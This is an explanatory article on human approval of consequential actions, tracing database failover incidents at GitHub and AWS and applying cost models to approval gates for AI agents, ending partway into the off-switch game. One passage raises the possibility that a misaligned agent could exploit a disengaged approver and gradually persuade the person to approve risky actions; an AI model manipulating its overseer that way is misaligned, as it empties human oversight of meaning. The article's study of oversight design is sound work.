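# Automatic detection with human approval: should AI agents propose consequential actions and wait for a person to confirm them?

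## What is failover with manual approval, and what is its equivalent in an AI agent?

Failover is the transfer of work from a failed computer system to a standby. Engineers build it into databases, networks and websites that have to keep running when a machine breaks. Strictly, the word covers only transfers that software makes by itself; engineers call a transfer that a person starts or approves a switchover. Some organisations use a mixture, known as "automated with manual approval", in which software detects the fault, waits for a person's approval, and then carries out the switch. Developers of AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, have built something similar. The agent works alone until it reaches an action that could do lasting damage, such as deleting data, sending money or changing a live system, and then waits for a person to approve it.

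### A primary, a standby and a heartbeat

An online shop might keep its orders in a database that runs on two servers. The primary accepts every new order, while the standby keeps a copy and stays ready to take over. *Failover*, a page in the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, describes the usual link between the two as a heartbeat, a mechanism that continually checks the connection and whether the primary still works. When the heartbeat stops, the standby becomes the new primary and the shop sends its orders there.

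A missing heartbeat doesn't prove that the primary has failed. An older edition of the PostgreSQL manual warns that a simple timeout is error-prone, because a network problem or a busy primary can be enough to trigger failover. If the standby takes over while the old primary is still running, both servers may accept orders, and each will hold some that the other lacks. Engineers call this "split brain", and the manual warns that it leads to confusion and, ultimately, data loss. One precaution, known as STONITH ("Shoot The Other Node In The Head"), is to make sure the old primary can no longer act as the primary.

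Another precaution is a witness server, a third machine used only to help tell a failed primary from a broken network. *Using a witness server*, from the documentation for the PostgreSQL failover tool repmgr, describes a primary and a standby in different data centres, with the witness in the same data centre as the primary. If the standby can reach the witness but not the primary, the primary has probably failed. If it can reach neither, the network between the data centres has probably failed, and the standby should remain a standby.

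Software applies a rule like that in seconds, but it can't account for information it wasn't given, such as a colleague replacing network equipment that afternoon. After outages that an automatic failover made worse, some database engineers began requiring a person to approve each failover.

### Detecting, proposing, deciding, executing

Failover with manual approval has four stages: software detects a fault, software proposes a response, a person decides, and software executes the decision. *Introducing Amazon Application Recovery Controller Region switch* describes a commercial example, a service from the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) for moving an application from one AWS geographic region to another.

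Alarms do the detecting, and AWS's *Create a trigger for a Region switch plan* explains that a customer can choose alarm conditions that start a recovery plan automatically. The plan is the proposal, a sequence of steps that the customer's engineers wrote beforehand. When execution reaches an approval step, it stops and waits. AWS's *ApprovePlanExecutionStep* documents the command that ends the wait. The command must identify the plan, the particular run and the step, and must contain either "approve" or "decline". A comment giving reasons is optional. In software terms, the decision is therefore one word from someone with the right permission, and the command doesn't show whether that person looked at anything first.

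Where the designer puts the pause matters as much as whether there is one. In the example plan that AWS's *Tutorial* builds, the software first starts enough servers in the standby region to match the original region's capacity. This step needs no approval because extra servers cost some money but harm nobody. The first approval comes before the plan shows visitors a maintenance page and runs a "fencing" step that stops the old region from accepting traffic. Another approval comes before the plan switches the database and redirects the traffic. If the engineers have set a time limit and nobody responds within it, execution pauses until someone chooses to retry the step, skip it and so bypass the approval, or cancel the plan.

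The terms are less settled than the design. For its Aurora database, AWS uses "failover" for a change that may lose data and "switchover" for one that loses none, regardless of who starts it. The older distinction, based on whether a person or the system starts the change, is the one that applies to AI agents.

### Where approval sits among the levels of automation

The idea of a machine that prepares an action and waits for approval is much older than cloud computing. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fully autonomous robots were not feasible for this work, so they described the possible ways to divide it, from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything. Later researchers condensed their three-page table into a list of ten levels.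 The version below follows *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), which adapted it from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
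| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Failover with manual approval is level 5. Failover in the strict sense starts at level 7.

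A single number for the whole arrangement hides which parts are automatic, though. Parasuraman and colleagues gave separate levels to four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. On these scales, failover with manual approval is highly automatic except at the approval step. Their decision function covers both proposing an action and deciding on it, but the approval step splits these between software, which selects the action, and a person, who authorises it.

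That split raises doubt about how much authority the person has. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party gathers and filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. An engineer who sees only what the recovery software displays is in roughly the second party's position. The engineer can still refuse, but the software has already determined which action is proposed and what evidence comes with it. Johnson and colleagues also recall that Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels for "a single elemental decisive step". The scale can therefore describe one choice, such as whether to switch this database now, but it was never meant to rate a whole system of people and machines.

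### Consent and veto

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. At level 5 the system does nothing, while at level 6 it goes ahead after a veto window, a delay in which the person can stop the action. Aviation researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. For example, the Airbus A320 uses management by consent for a programmed descent from cruising altitude, which its flight management system will not begin until the pilot enables it.

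In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. A database outage is usually both urgent and critical, so by the pilots' preferences its urgency favours exception and its criticality favours consent. The survey recorded only preferences, so it doesn't show whether consent is safer.

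A veto window, in which the computer informs a person "in plenty of time to stop it", also requires that person to watch and assess the computer's activity in the meantime and to have some means of stopping it, as Johnson and colleagues observe. The diagram they adapted from the 1978 table contains no stop function. Someone who is asleep when the notice arrives can't use their veto, whereas a system that requires consent would leave the fault unrepaired while they slept.

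### The same arrangement in an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define AI agents broadly, as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. Most of the agents that matter for approval are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools, for example to search the web, run a command or send an email.

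The language model cannot access a database directly. It produces text, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call is a request for one action that names a tool and supplies its inputs in an agreed format. An ordinary program around the model reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. Because the request and its execution are separate steps, a developer can put an approval gate between them. The program then holds the call, shows a person an approval request describing the proposed action, and runs the tool only if the person approves.

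Suppose the online shop has an agent looking after its database. The last backup was made at midnight. At ten in the morning, attempts to read the orders start to fail. The agent makes tool calls to read the error log and inspect the disk, concludes that the database files are corrupt, and proposes to restore the midnight backup. The restore would get the shop working again within minutes, but it would overwrite ten hours of orders. That may be the best option if the files are beyond repair. But if the disk is just full, the restore would destroy good data when deleting some old logs would have fixed the problem.

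This restore is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects with a reasonable amount of time and money. If someone first copies the damaged database to another disk, the same command becomes fairly safe, because the copy still contains the ten hours of orders. No similar precaution makes an email to a customer reversible. Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the command, so a gate that checks only for dangerous-sounding commands will stop some harmless calls and miss some harmful ones.

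### Two ways to arrive at the same request

The example is a "remedy case", in which an agent finds an existing fault and proposes a remedy. It works like failover with manual approval, except that the agent replaces the alarms and the recovery plan. The shop is already losing business, and it loses more every minute the person spends reading the request.

An agent can also reach that restore during ordinary work. For example, a developer asks it to load last night's backup onto a test server to try out a new feature. The agent takes the server's address from a settings file, but the address is the live database's. Nothing is broken, but a rule in the surrounding program detects that the next tool call would overwrite live data and holds it for approval. We can call this the risky-step case.

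In the remedy case, the proposal responds to a problem that software has already detected. In the risky-step case, the agent proposes the action first, as one routine call among many, and software can only then detect the danger, which lies in the proposal itself. Rejecting a remedy leaves the shop broken, while rejecting the mistaken restore leaves it working and makes the developer wait a little longer for her test data. Experience with databases therefore applies most directly to the remedy case, and less to an agent whose ordinary work keeps producing steps that a rule might flag.

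### The person as approver

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and expert knowledge. At level 4 the user is an approver. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control. In their account, developers choose the level, so even a very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action.

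The agent contacts the approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, a failure that blocks further work or a consequential action that needs a signature. Users can specify in advance which actions require approval. These levels describe the user's role over a whole task, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe a single decision, so the two scales do not correspond. An agent with an approver may take hundreds of steps at level 7 or above on the older scale and drop to level 5 only when an action needs approval.

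Like a level 4 agent, a level 1 agent that suggests an action must wait for the user's approval before taking it. But the level 1 user has been directing the work and knows what led to the suggestion, while the level 4 approver may have been doing something else for an hour. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions, where mistakes do not carry significant risk. Using level 4 approval gates to protect against irreversible actions fits poorly with that recommendation, because the approver is then asked to decide when the stakes are highest.

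They leave several questions about the approver open. One is how to keep a disengaged user from rubber-stamping requests, a problem others call approval fatigue. Another is whether a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims contrary to its user's, could exploit that disengagement and gradually persuade the user to approve risky actions. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. In the risky-step case, a separate rule decides this instead of the agent, but somebody still has to write a rule that recognises the live database.

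Feng and colleagues also compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval to do so. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the user only has to give a simple approval, even though a safety assessment might rate the second as safer.

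## Why did database engineers put a person before the switch, and where did they take the person out?

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has published accounts of two incidents in which automatic failover did more harm than the original fault. After the first, in 2012, it allowed only its staff to start a failover of its main database. By 2018 it had automated failover again. After the second incident, it barred automatic failover between regions but kept it within a region. Microsoft, Amazon and the software company HashiCorp now give similar advice.

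### September 2012: an overloaded primary

In August 2012 GitHub moved its main database to a cluster of three servers. Software regularly checked the health of the primary server and could move the primary role to another server. On Monday 10 September, engineers began a migration (a change to the database's structure) using a method meant to keep the site running. GitHub wrote that week in *GitHub availability this week* that the migration put more load on the primary than the operations team had seen in previous migrations.

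The primary was overloaded and failed its health checks. The software stopped the database there and moved the primary role to a second server with a cold cache. That server had hardly any frequently used data in memory, so its queries were slow. When the whole site's traffic arrived at once, it failed its checks too, and the software moved the role back to the first server. An engineer then put the cluster into maintenance mode, which turned off health checks and automatic failover, and the site slowly recovered as the cache filled.

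The next morning a developer noticed wrong results coming from the standby. Maintenance mode had also blocked the commands that should have set the standby to copy data from the current primary, so its data was out of date. The engineer turned maintenance mode off to let the software correct this. Part of the software crashed, and the cluster split into a pair of servers and a single server that ignored most of each other's messages. GitHub had configured the cluster to act only if a majority of servers agreed, but both sides tried to elect a primary anyway. The pair's election failed and its database stopped. The single server, which had the out-of-date data, became primary at 8:19.

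Staff powered it off at 8:26, which took the whole site down. In those seven minutes the machine had given new records ID numbers that didn't match the ones in another of GitHub's data stores. Some events appeared on the wrong users' dashboards, and outsiders could open 16 private repositories. Over the two days the site was down for an hour and 46 minutes and slow for another hour.

GitHub judged that if anyone had asked a member of the operations team on either day whether to fail over, "the answer would have been a resounding no". It changed the configuration so that only staff could start a failover of the primary. This is stricter than requiring approval, because the software no longer starts the process.

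GitHub wrote this after seeing how the failovers turned out, so the answer may have been less obvious at the time. Still, an operator on Monday would have known that a migration was running, which the health check didn't take into account. On Tuesday, however, an engineer contributed to the failure. Using maintenance mode was reasonable, but it left the standby out of date, and turning the mode off again triggered the crash. An approver would probably have kept the old data out of service, but the cluster would still have split.

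### A better rule, or a person?

Better rules alone would have prevented some of this. Matsunobu (2012), who created the failover tool MHA for MySQL, the database GitHub uses, responded to the outage in *Automating master failover is possible but needs care*. A newly promoted server with an empty cache may run at least ten times slower, so a failover caused by load tends to cause another. MHA therefore doesn't fail over when the primary reports too many connections, and by default it won't fail over again within eight hours of the last failover. The second rule would have stopped Monday's switch back, and a rule against failing over because of load might have prevented the first switch.

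Automatic recovery can still lead to repeated crashes. *Autopsy of a Cascading Outage from a MySQL Crashing Bug* (Gagné and Narayanaswamy, 2024) describes an application query that crashed a database. After the automatic recovery, the application sent the query again and the database crashed again. The cascade ended with the whole data store unavailable and some data lost.

Tuesday's outage is harder to blame on a missing rule, because GitHub had a sensible majority requirement and the software broke it. Scale-Out Blog's *automated database failover is weird* (2012), by a developer of another failover product, argues that the real obstacle is how unexpected the problems in live clusters are. Its author had repeatedly seen systems misbehave in ways he would never have thought of. A person can help in such a case even without understanding the fault, by noticing that something is odd and refusing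 to make it worse.

But the same post defends automation. People go on holiday, their phones run out of power, and they are not at their best when an alarm wakes them at 3:30 in the morning. An inexperienced engineer working manually can also do great damage.

Craigslist, the classified advertising site, divided the work between an operator and a script. *Handling Database Failover at Craigslist* (Zawodny, 2012) describes a tool that checks all the available standbys and lists the most suitable ones for an operator to choose from. A script then carries out as much of the switch as possible. Zawodny expected the tool to cut the time during which nobody could post anything new from 10–20 minutes to less than five. Craigslist had never used it in a real failure, though, and Zawodny wondered whether the minutes saved were worth the risk of a hidden bug that could extend a 20-minute interruption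 to hours.

Readers of that post disagreed about who could do this. Shlomi Noach called purely manual failover a privilege of larger companies, which can keep experienced database staff on call in shifts. Gavin Towey pointed out that at night it takes a long time to wake the right person, get them connected and have them decide, and asked whether anyone would prefer a 20-minute outage to a 20-second one. The answer depends on how often the 20-second switch goes wrong and how much harm it does when it does. The database specialist Peter Zaitsev calculated a break-even point for this trade-off.

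### October 2018: 43 seconds and a day

GitHub eventually automated the switch. *MySQL High Availability at GitHub*, published in June 2018, describes how a program called Orchestrator detected a failed primary server, promoted a replacement and redirected the traffic, usually within 10 to 13 seconds in total. Copies of Orchestrator ran in several data centres and needed a majority to act, so a data centre cut off from the others couldn't promote a server of its own. GitHub reported no premature failovers.

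GitHub also reported that if a data centre containing the primary lost its outside connections, applications inside could keep writing to that primary while Orchestrator promoted another server elsewhere. GitHub was still working on a reliable way to shut down the old primary.

On 21 October 2018, at 22:52 UTC, work to replace failing optical equipment cut the link between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre. The link came back after 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* explains that by then the copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud had formed a majority and started moving the primaries to the West Coast. When the link returned, GitHub's applications immediately began writing to the primaries there.

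This was split brain, in which each side holds writes that the other lacks. The East Coast databases had a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 on one of the busiest clusters, and the West Coast databases were now accepting new ones.

Even that few can be hard to copy across, because databases commonly number their records in sequence. Suppose the online shop's last order before such a break is number 5,000. The next order to reach the East Coast is for a kettle, and the next to reach the West Coast is for a lamp. Both become order 5,001. If one database tries to copy the other's changes, the numbers collide and the copying fails. Payments and deliveries may already refer to order 5,001, so renumbering the kettle order means tracing every record that refers to it. *Un-split brain MySQL via gh-mysql-rewind*, by GitHub's database team, describes the collisions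 and a tool that the team later released to deal with them. The tool finds the writes made only on the old primary and undoes them in reverse order so that the server can rejoin as a standby, but someone still has to decide that those writes can be discarded.

Switching back was therefore unsafe. By the time engineers were weighing their options, the West Coast databases had taken more than 30 minutes of writes, and returning to the East Coast databases as they stood would have lost them. GitHub decided to keep the writes, although this made the service unusable for many people because applications on the East Coast now had to reach across the country for most database calls. Engineers restored the East Coast databases from backups, which took hours because some held terabytes of data, and then let them catch up with the West Coast. All the primaries were back on the East Coast by 11:12 the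 next morning, but clearing the backlog of other work took until 23:03, 24 hours and 11 minutes after service first degraded.

### Would an approver have helped?

GitHub's monitoring sent the first alerts at 22:54, after the link was working again. By 23:02 the first responders had found that many database clusters were in an unexpected arrangement. At 23:13 GitHub called in more of its database engineers.

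If Orchestrator had sent an approval request at 22:52 and waited, the request would probably still have been unanswered when the link came back. Whoever opened it would have found the data centre reachable again and no reason to switch. This is an inference from the times that GitHub doesn't make, and it assumes only that an engineer takes more than 43 seconds to respond to an alert and look at the network.

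This is a slightly awkward argument for human judgment, because most of the benefit would have come from the engineer's slowness. A timer that made Orchestrator wait two minutes and check again could have had the same effect without disturbing anyone, though it would have added two minutes of outage whenever a primary really had failed. *Autopsy of a MySQL automation disaster* (Gagné, 2019) describes this trade-off as unavoidable, because fast failure detection is unreliable and more reliable detection means longer outages. A human approver might have taken ten minutes, and if a fire had destroyed the data centre, customers would have faced an outage for all ten.

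GitHub's remedy was narrower than its remedy in 2012. It decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting a primary across regional boundaries, but said that electing a new primary within a region was "generally safe". Orchestrator had behaved as configured, but the configuration mistakenly let it choose an arrangement that the applications couldn't support. GitHub also concluded that tighter operational controls and faster responses were not enough for a system this complicated, and planned to cause faults deliberately to see what would happen.

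### An approval that came too early

To prevent repeated failovers, Orchestrator won't start another automatic recovery on the same cluster for a set period after the first, unless a person acknowledges the first. The case in Gagné's talk shows how such a safeguard can fail.

Two database servers in one data centre failed together, and Orchestrator correctly promoted a server in another data centre to primary. The failed pair later came back with old data and formed a separate cluster, with one as primary and the other as standby. Engineers took down that cluster's primary to rebuild it, although rebuilding the standby instead would have been safe, and set Orchestrator to ignore the primary's absence for four hours. The rebuild took longer than that, so Orchestrator detected that the primary was missing and promoted the standby. A script then redirected the applications to it, so they wrote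 new data to a server that lacked everything written since the first failure.

Gagné suspects that someone had acknowledged the first recovery too early, and adds that the blocking period was probably too short. If he's right, a person removed the barrier to the second failover, but hours before it happened and without seeing what it would do. Nobody reviewed the decision to promote that particular server. Having a person approve that promotion at the moment of the switch would have been a much better safeguard than a general confirmation that the last problem was over.

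### Limiting automation without an approver

AWS had a similar problem with false alarms in October 2025 and solved it differently. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the problem in its load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many machines. A health-checking system began using new servers before their network settings had reached them, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its checks. This overloaded the checking system, and automatic failover then removed working capacity from service.

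AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back into service, and re-enabled it at 2:09 p.m. Afterward, AWS chose to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

Such a limit restricts the damage a false alarm can do, even if nobody is watching. It suits load balancers because software can remove a tenth of their capacity and leave the rest in service. A database usually has one primary, and software can't partly promote a standby to replace it.

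### What cloud providers recommend now

Microsoft offers two policies for moving a group of databases in its Azure SQL service to another region. Under the customer-managed policy, which Microsoft strongly recommends, the customer starts the switch. Under the Microsoft-managed policy, Microsoft starts it, but only in a widespread regional outage and after a grace period of at least an hour, because people have to verify how large the outage is and try to fix it. Microsoft then switches every group in the region that has this policy, including databases that still work.

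These policies used to be called "Manual" and "Automatic", according to rsetlem, Jeremic and Andzic (2024), in *Azure SQL DB & MI Disaster Recovery*. "Automatic" was misleading, since people at Microsoft made the decision. Rsetlem and colleagues urge customers to keep that decision for themselves, so they can weigh the effects of the outage against the data they might lose. Microsoft can't easily do that for them, because five minutes of missing records might be a nuisance to a shop but a disaster for a payments company.

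AWS's *Multi-Region fundamental 4* advises automating every step of a regional failover except the decision to begin it. It recommends that a few people, chosen beforehand, make that decision and consider data loss when they do. The approval step in AWS's Region switch service is one way to arrange this. According to AWS's *ExecutionApprovalConfiguration*, engineers must specify an approval role, which determines who has permission to answer. They may also set a timeout of one minute or more, but AWS doesn't require one, even though an unanswered request can be as troublesome here as it is for an AI agent. The approval step is also optional, and if a customer leaves it out and lets alarms start the plan, a regional failover can begin without a human decision.

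HashiCorp gives customers of Vault, its software for storing passwords and encryption keys, less choice. Vault automatically elects a new leader if a server fails, and with the recommended layout it keeps working even if two of a region's three zones (separate groups of data centres) fail. But HashiCorp's *Disaster recovery operations* says Vault deliberately has no automatic failover to a disaster-recovery cluster in another region. Customers can automate this failover themselves, but HashiCorp advises against making it fully automatic.

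Instead it suggests questions for staff to answer first. One is whether current maintenance could be causing a false alarm, which would have been worth asking at GitHub in 2012 and 2018. Another is whether the standby has already copied the problem. If someone has accidentally revoked thousands of passwords, the standby will have copied that change, so switching to it won't restore them.

HashiCorp strictly separates the decision to switch regions from the switch itself on its own cloud platform, as Raabe describes in *How HashiCorp made cross-Region switchover seamless with Amazon Application Recovery Controller*. Monitoring alerts an incident team, which checks that the fault is confined to one region, that spare equipment there can't solve it, and that waiting for the region to recover would hurt customers too much. An authorised operator then sends one command, and all traffic moves in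 about two minutes without further human action. The team rehearses the procedure every month.

### Why the line falls between regions

Distance affects how much data a failover can lose. A primary can wait for a standby in the same data centre to confirm receipt of each change. GitHub's primaries waited up to half a second for this, so GitHub expected a local failover to lose nothing. It considered the same guarantee too demanding for the loss of a whole data centre. A remote standby usually runs slightly behind, so a sudden switch to it leaves the latest writes only on the old primary or loses them entirely.

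Software also has more trouble confirming that a distant primary is dead. It can often check a nearby server in several ways and cut its power before promoting another, but Matsunobu observes that both may be impossible when a whole data centre is unreachable. He recommended alerting staff at once and leaving that failover to them, and he had used his own tool for manual failovers far more often than for automatic ones.

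Waiting for a person does more harm in a local failover than in a regional one. Single servers fail much more often than regions do, and spending ten minutes finding an engineer would turn a 13-second interruption into a serious outage. Regional failovers are rare and may take minutes anyway, so a ten-minute wait matters less, especially compared with the day GitHub spent recovering from a mistaken regional failover.

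Distance alone isn't decisive, however, because Azure SQL can also move a database between regions without losing anything. It does this by bringing the standby fully up to date before the switch, which works only while the primary is accessible, as in a drill or a planned move. In a real outage, the customer may only be able to force an immediate switch, which abandons any records that haven't reached the standby. Somebody then has to decide whether restoring service now is worth losing those records, often without knowing how many there are or whether the old region will return in a minute.

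## When is waiting for a person better than acting at once?

Every approval request takes time, but it prevents harm only when the proposal is bad and the person refuses it. Whether approval is worthwhile depends on a few quantities that a system's owner can at least estimate. Zaitsev estimated two of them in a 2012 post about GitHub's outage, written for Percona, the database company he co-founded.

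### Fifteen minutes against two hours

Zaitsev assumed that a person needs 15 minutes on average to inspect a failed database and start the switch. An automatic switch is immediate, but if it goes wrong, engineers need a couple of hours to repair the result. Waiting for approval therefore adds 15 minutes of downtime to every failure, while switching automatically adds an average of 120 minutes multiplied by the share of switches that go wrong. The two are equal when one in eight automatic switches goes wrong (15/120). On uptime alone, approval is better until engineers are confident that the automation goes wrong less often than that.

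The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two times. If nobody is on call and a response takes an hour, it moves to one in two. If a bad switch causes a day of disruption, as GitHub's did in 2018, it moves to about one in a hundred.

Engineers don't know how often their automation goes wrong until they have a record of its decisions. Zaitsev advised having a person make the first few switches to a backup server while the software logs what it would have done, and automating the decision only after the software has chosen well in about ten real incidents. A well-kept server fails perhaps once a year, so a small company would replace its hardware and software before it had collected ten incidents, whereas a company with 1,000 identical pairs of servers sees failures almost daily. He therefore recommended automatic failover mainly for large systems.

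Ten incidents are too few to show that software is reliable, because software that goes wrong in one case in eight still has a 26% chance of handling all ten correctly. It takes 23 incidents without an error to push that chance below 5%. An AI agent can build up a long record in an afternoon, but its tool calls are not alike, and a thousand harmless file edits reveal little about how it would restore a database. The log is also useful only if the person decides independently, since someone who approves whatever the agent proposes will produce a record of perfect agreement even when the agent is wrong.

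### A person who makes mistakes

Zaitsev's calculation allows for mistakes by the software but assumes that the person stops every bad switch. If the person stops only half of them, approval prevents half as much harm for the same 15-minute wait, and is worthwhile only if the software goes wrong in more than one case in four. If the person stops no more than one bad switch in eight, approval is not worthwhile even if every automatic switch would go wrong.

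Human-factors researchers had already published a more general method. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, choose between a person and a machine by comparing how often each misses a real failure and how often each raises a false alarm. They weigh these rates by the costs of the mistakes and by how common failures are. An approval gate uses the machine and the person one after the other, so the calculation is slightly different. It needs six quantities:

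- p, the share of proposals that are harmful
- H, the average loss from carrying out a harmful proposal
- d, the catch rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that the person refuses
- c, the cost of each request in the person's time and in delay
- f, the share of good proposals that the person wrongly refuses
- B, the average loss from refusing a good proposal

Without a gate, the expected loss per proposal is p·H. With a gate, every proposal costs c. Harmful proposals that the person misses add p·(1 − d)·H, and good proposals that the person refuses add (1 − p)·f·B. The gate pays when the total is smaller than p·H:

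c + p·(1 − d)·H + (1 − p)·f·B < p·H

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·H from both sides leaves

**p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·B**

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the loss the gate causes. Zaitsev's calculation is the case where d = 1, f = 0, H = 120 minutes and c = 15.

### How large does the loss have to be?

Suppose one proposal in a thousand is harmful and each approval request costs 50 cents, or about 30 seconds of work by someone paid $60 an hour. If the person never refuses a good proposal, requiring approval saves money when H is more than $500 divided by the catch rate. The last column of the table assumes that the person wrongly refuses 1% of good proposals, at a loss of $50 each.

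| Catch rate (d) | Gate pays if a harmful action loses more than | With 1% wrong refusals at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $556 | $1,111 |
| 0.136 | $3,676 | $7,349 |
| 0.05 | $10,000 | $19,990 |

The 0.9 is an assumption about a careful reviewer. The other two figures are catch rates for paid testers using a coding agent, overall and after 50 or more requests. They come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Replacing the careful reviewer with one tired by 50 or more requests makes the break-even loss 18 times larger. Requiring approval for actions that could lose $2,000 is worthwhile with the careful reviewer but wastes money with the tired one.

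Raising p, the share of held proposals that are harmful, helps as much as raising d, the catch rate, because the formula multiplies them. If a rule lets 19 out of 20 proposals through without asking a person, but still holds every harmful one, p rises from one in 1,000 to one in 50. With a catch rate of 0.136 and no wrong refusals, the break-even loss then falls from $3,676 to $184.

These numbers suit the risky-step case, in which an agent doing ordinary work occasionally proposes something dangerous. In the remedy case, something is already broken, so waiting is expensive, and wrong diagnoses may be fairly common. Suppose the online shop loses $100 for every minute it is down and an engineer takes ten minutes to answer, so that c is $1,000. Suppose also that one proposed restore in ten is a mistake, and that a mistaken restore destroys $50,000 worth of orders. An engineer who catches 90%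 of the mistakes saves $4,500 per request on average, which is well above the cost of waiting. An engineer who catches 13.6% saves only $680, so the shop would do better to let the agent act at once. An engineer woken for a single restore will probably read it more carefully than a tester reads the fiftieth prompt of a session, and waiting is worthwhile in this example only if that is true.

### A reviewer can add errors

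In the table, the person wrongly refused only one in every hundred good proposals, but these refusals nearly doubled every threshold because good proposals are so much more common than harmful ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which covers the general problem of when a classifier should hand a case to a person, includes a test for this. Handing over a set of cases makes the decisions more accurate only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. By that test, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time should never check an agent that is right 99.9% of the time.

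But accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Out of 1,000 proposals, this reviewer would wrongly refuse about 50 good ones and have a 95% chance of stopping the one harmful one. That may be worthwhile if a refusal just makes the agent try another way. Leaving aside the burden of asking, requiring approval is better if a harmful action does more than about 53 times as much damage as a wrong refusal.

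*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A person should check a figure only if the check lowers its chance of being wrong by more than the cost of the check divided by the loss from an error. Someone who mistypes one figure in a hundred shouldn't retype figures that the software gets wrong one time in a thousand, even if retyping costs nothing.

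### Can the agent estimate its own chance of error?

The value of p differs between proposals, so someone has to estimate it for each one. One option is to let the agent make the estimate and ask a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that such an agent should ask when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/H. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking (H = 4c), the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. The rule has no term for human error, so it assumes the reviewer is never wrong.

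One study tested eight language models, none of them among today's strongest, on real decisions people had made, such as whether to approve a loan. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the models varied widely in when they asked a person rather than acting. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini switched from mostly asking to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Without that information, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

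DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model on worked examples of the cost calculation. It then made the right choice in every test except one borderline case, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. When they stopped giving it the accuracy figure, it made up its own and was right about 84% of the time. Training can evidently teach a model to do the calculation, but it doesn't give the model a reliable accuracy figure to use.

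### Each request makes the next one less useful

The formula treats each proposal separately and takes d to be a fixed property of the person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lets mistakes build on each other, so an unreviewed action does more harm when the actions before it were also unreviewed. In its examples, people should review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of review, almost all of them when it is 80% of that cost, and all of them at higher percentages. But the calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, however many actions they see.

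In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan tested this version on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automatic guard allowed the 36% of actions it rated least risky and the reviewer saw the rest, that share fell to 42%, even though the guard itself let some dangerous actions through. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so only the direction of the result is informative, and only if real reviewers tire in roughly this way.

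If frequent requests lower a reviewer's catch rate, then c, the 50 cents it takes to answer a request, understates the cost of asking about low-stakes actions. Suppose an action could lose $50,000 and is harmful one time in a thousand. Reviewing it saves $6.80 on average at a catch rate of 0.136, but only $2.50 if a long run of earlier requests has lowered the rate to 0.05. The $4.30 difference is a cost of those earlier requests, on top of the 50 cents each took to answer. A request about an action that could lose $300 isn't worth 50 cents even at a catch rate of 0.136, since it prevents about four cents of harm. Requiring approval for that action as an extra precaution would also lower the catch rate, making the $50,000 action more dangerous.

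### The off-switch game

A well-known argument in AI safety seems to show that waiting for a person is never a mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, wanted to know when a robot would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. Their robot is considering an action worth U to a human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which. It has three options:

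- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it proceed or switches it off.

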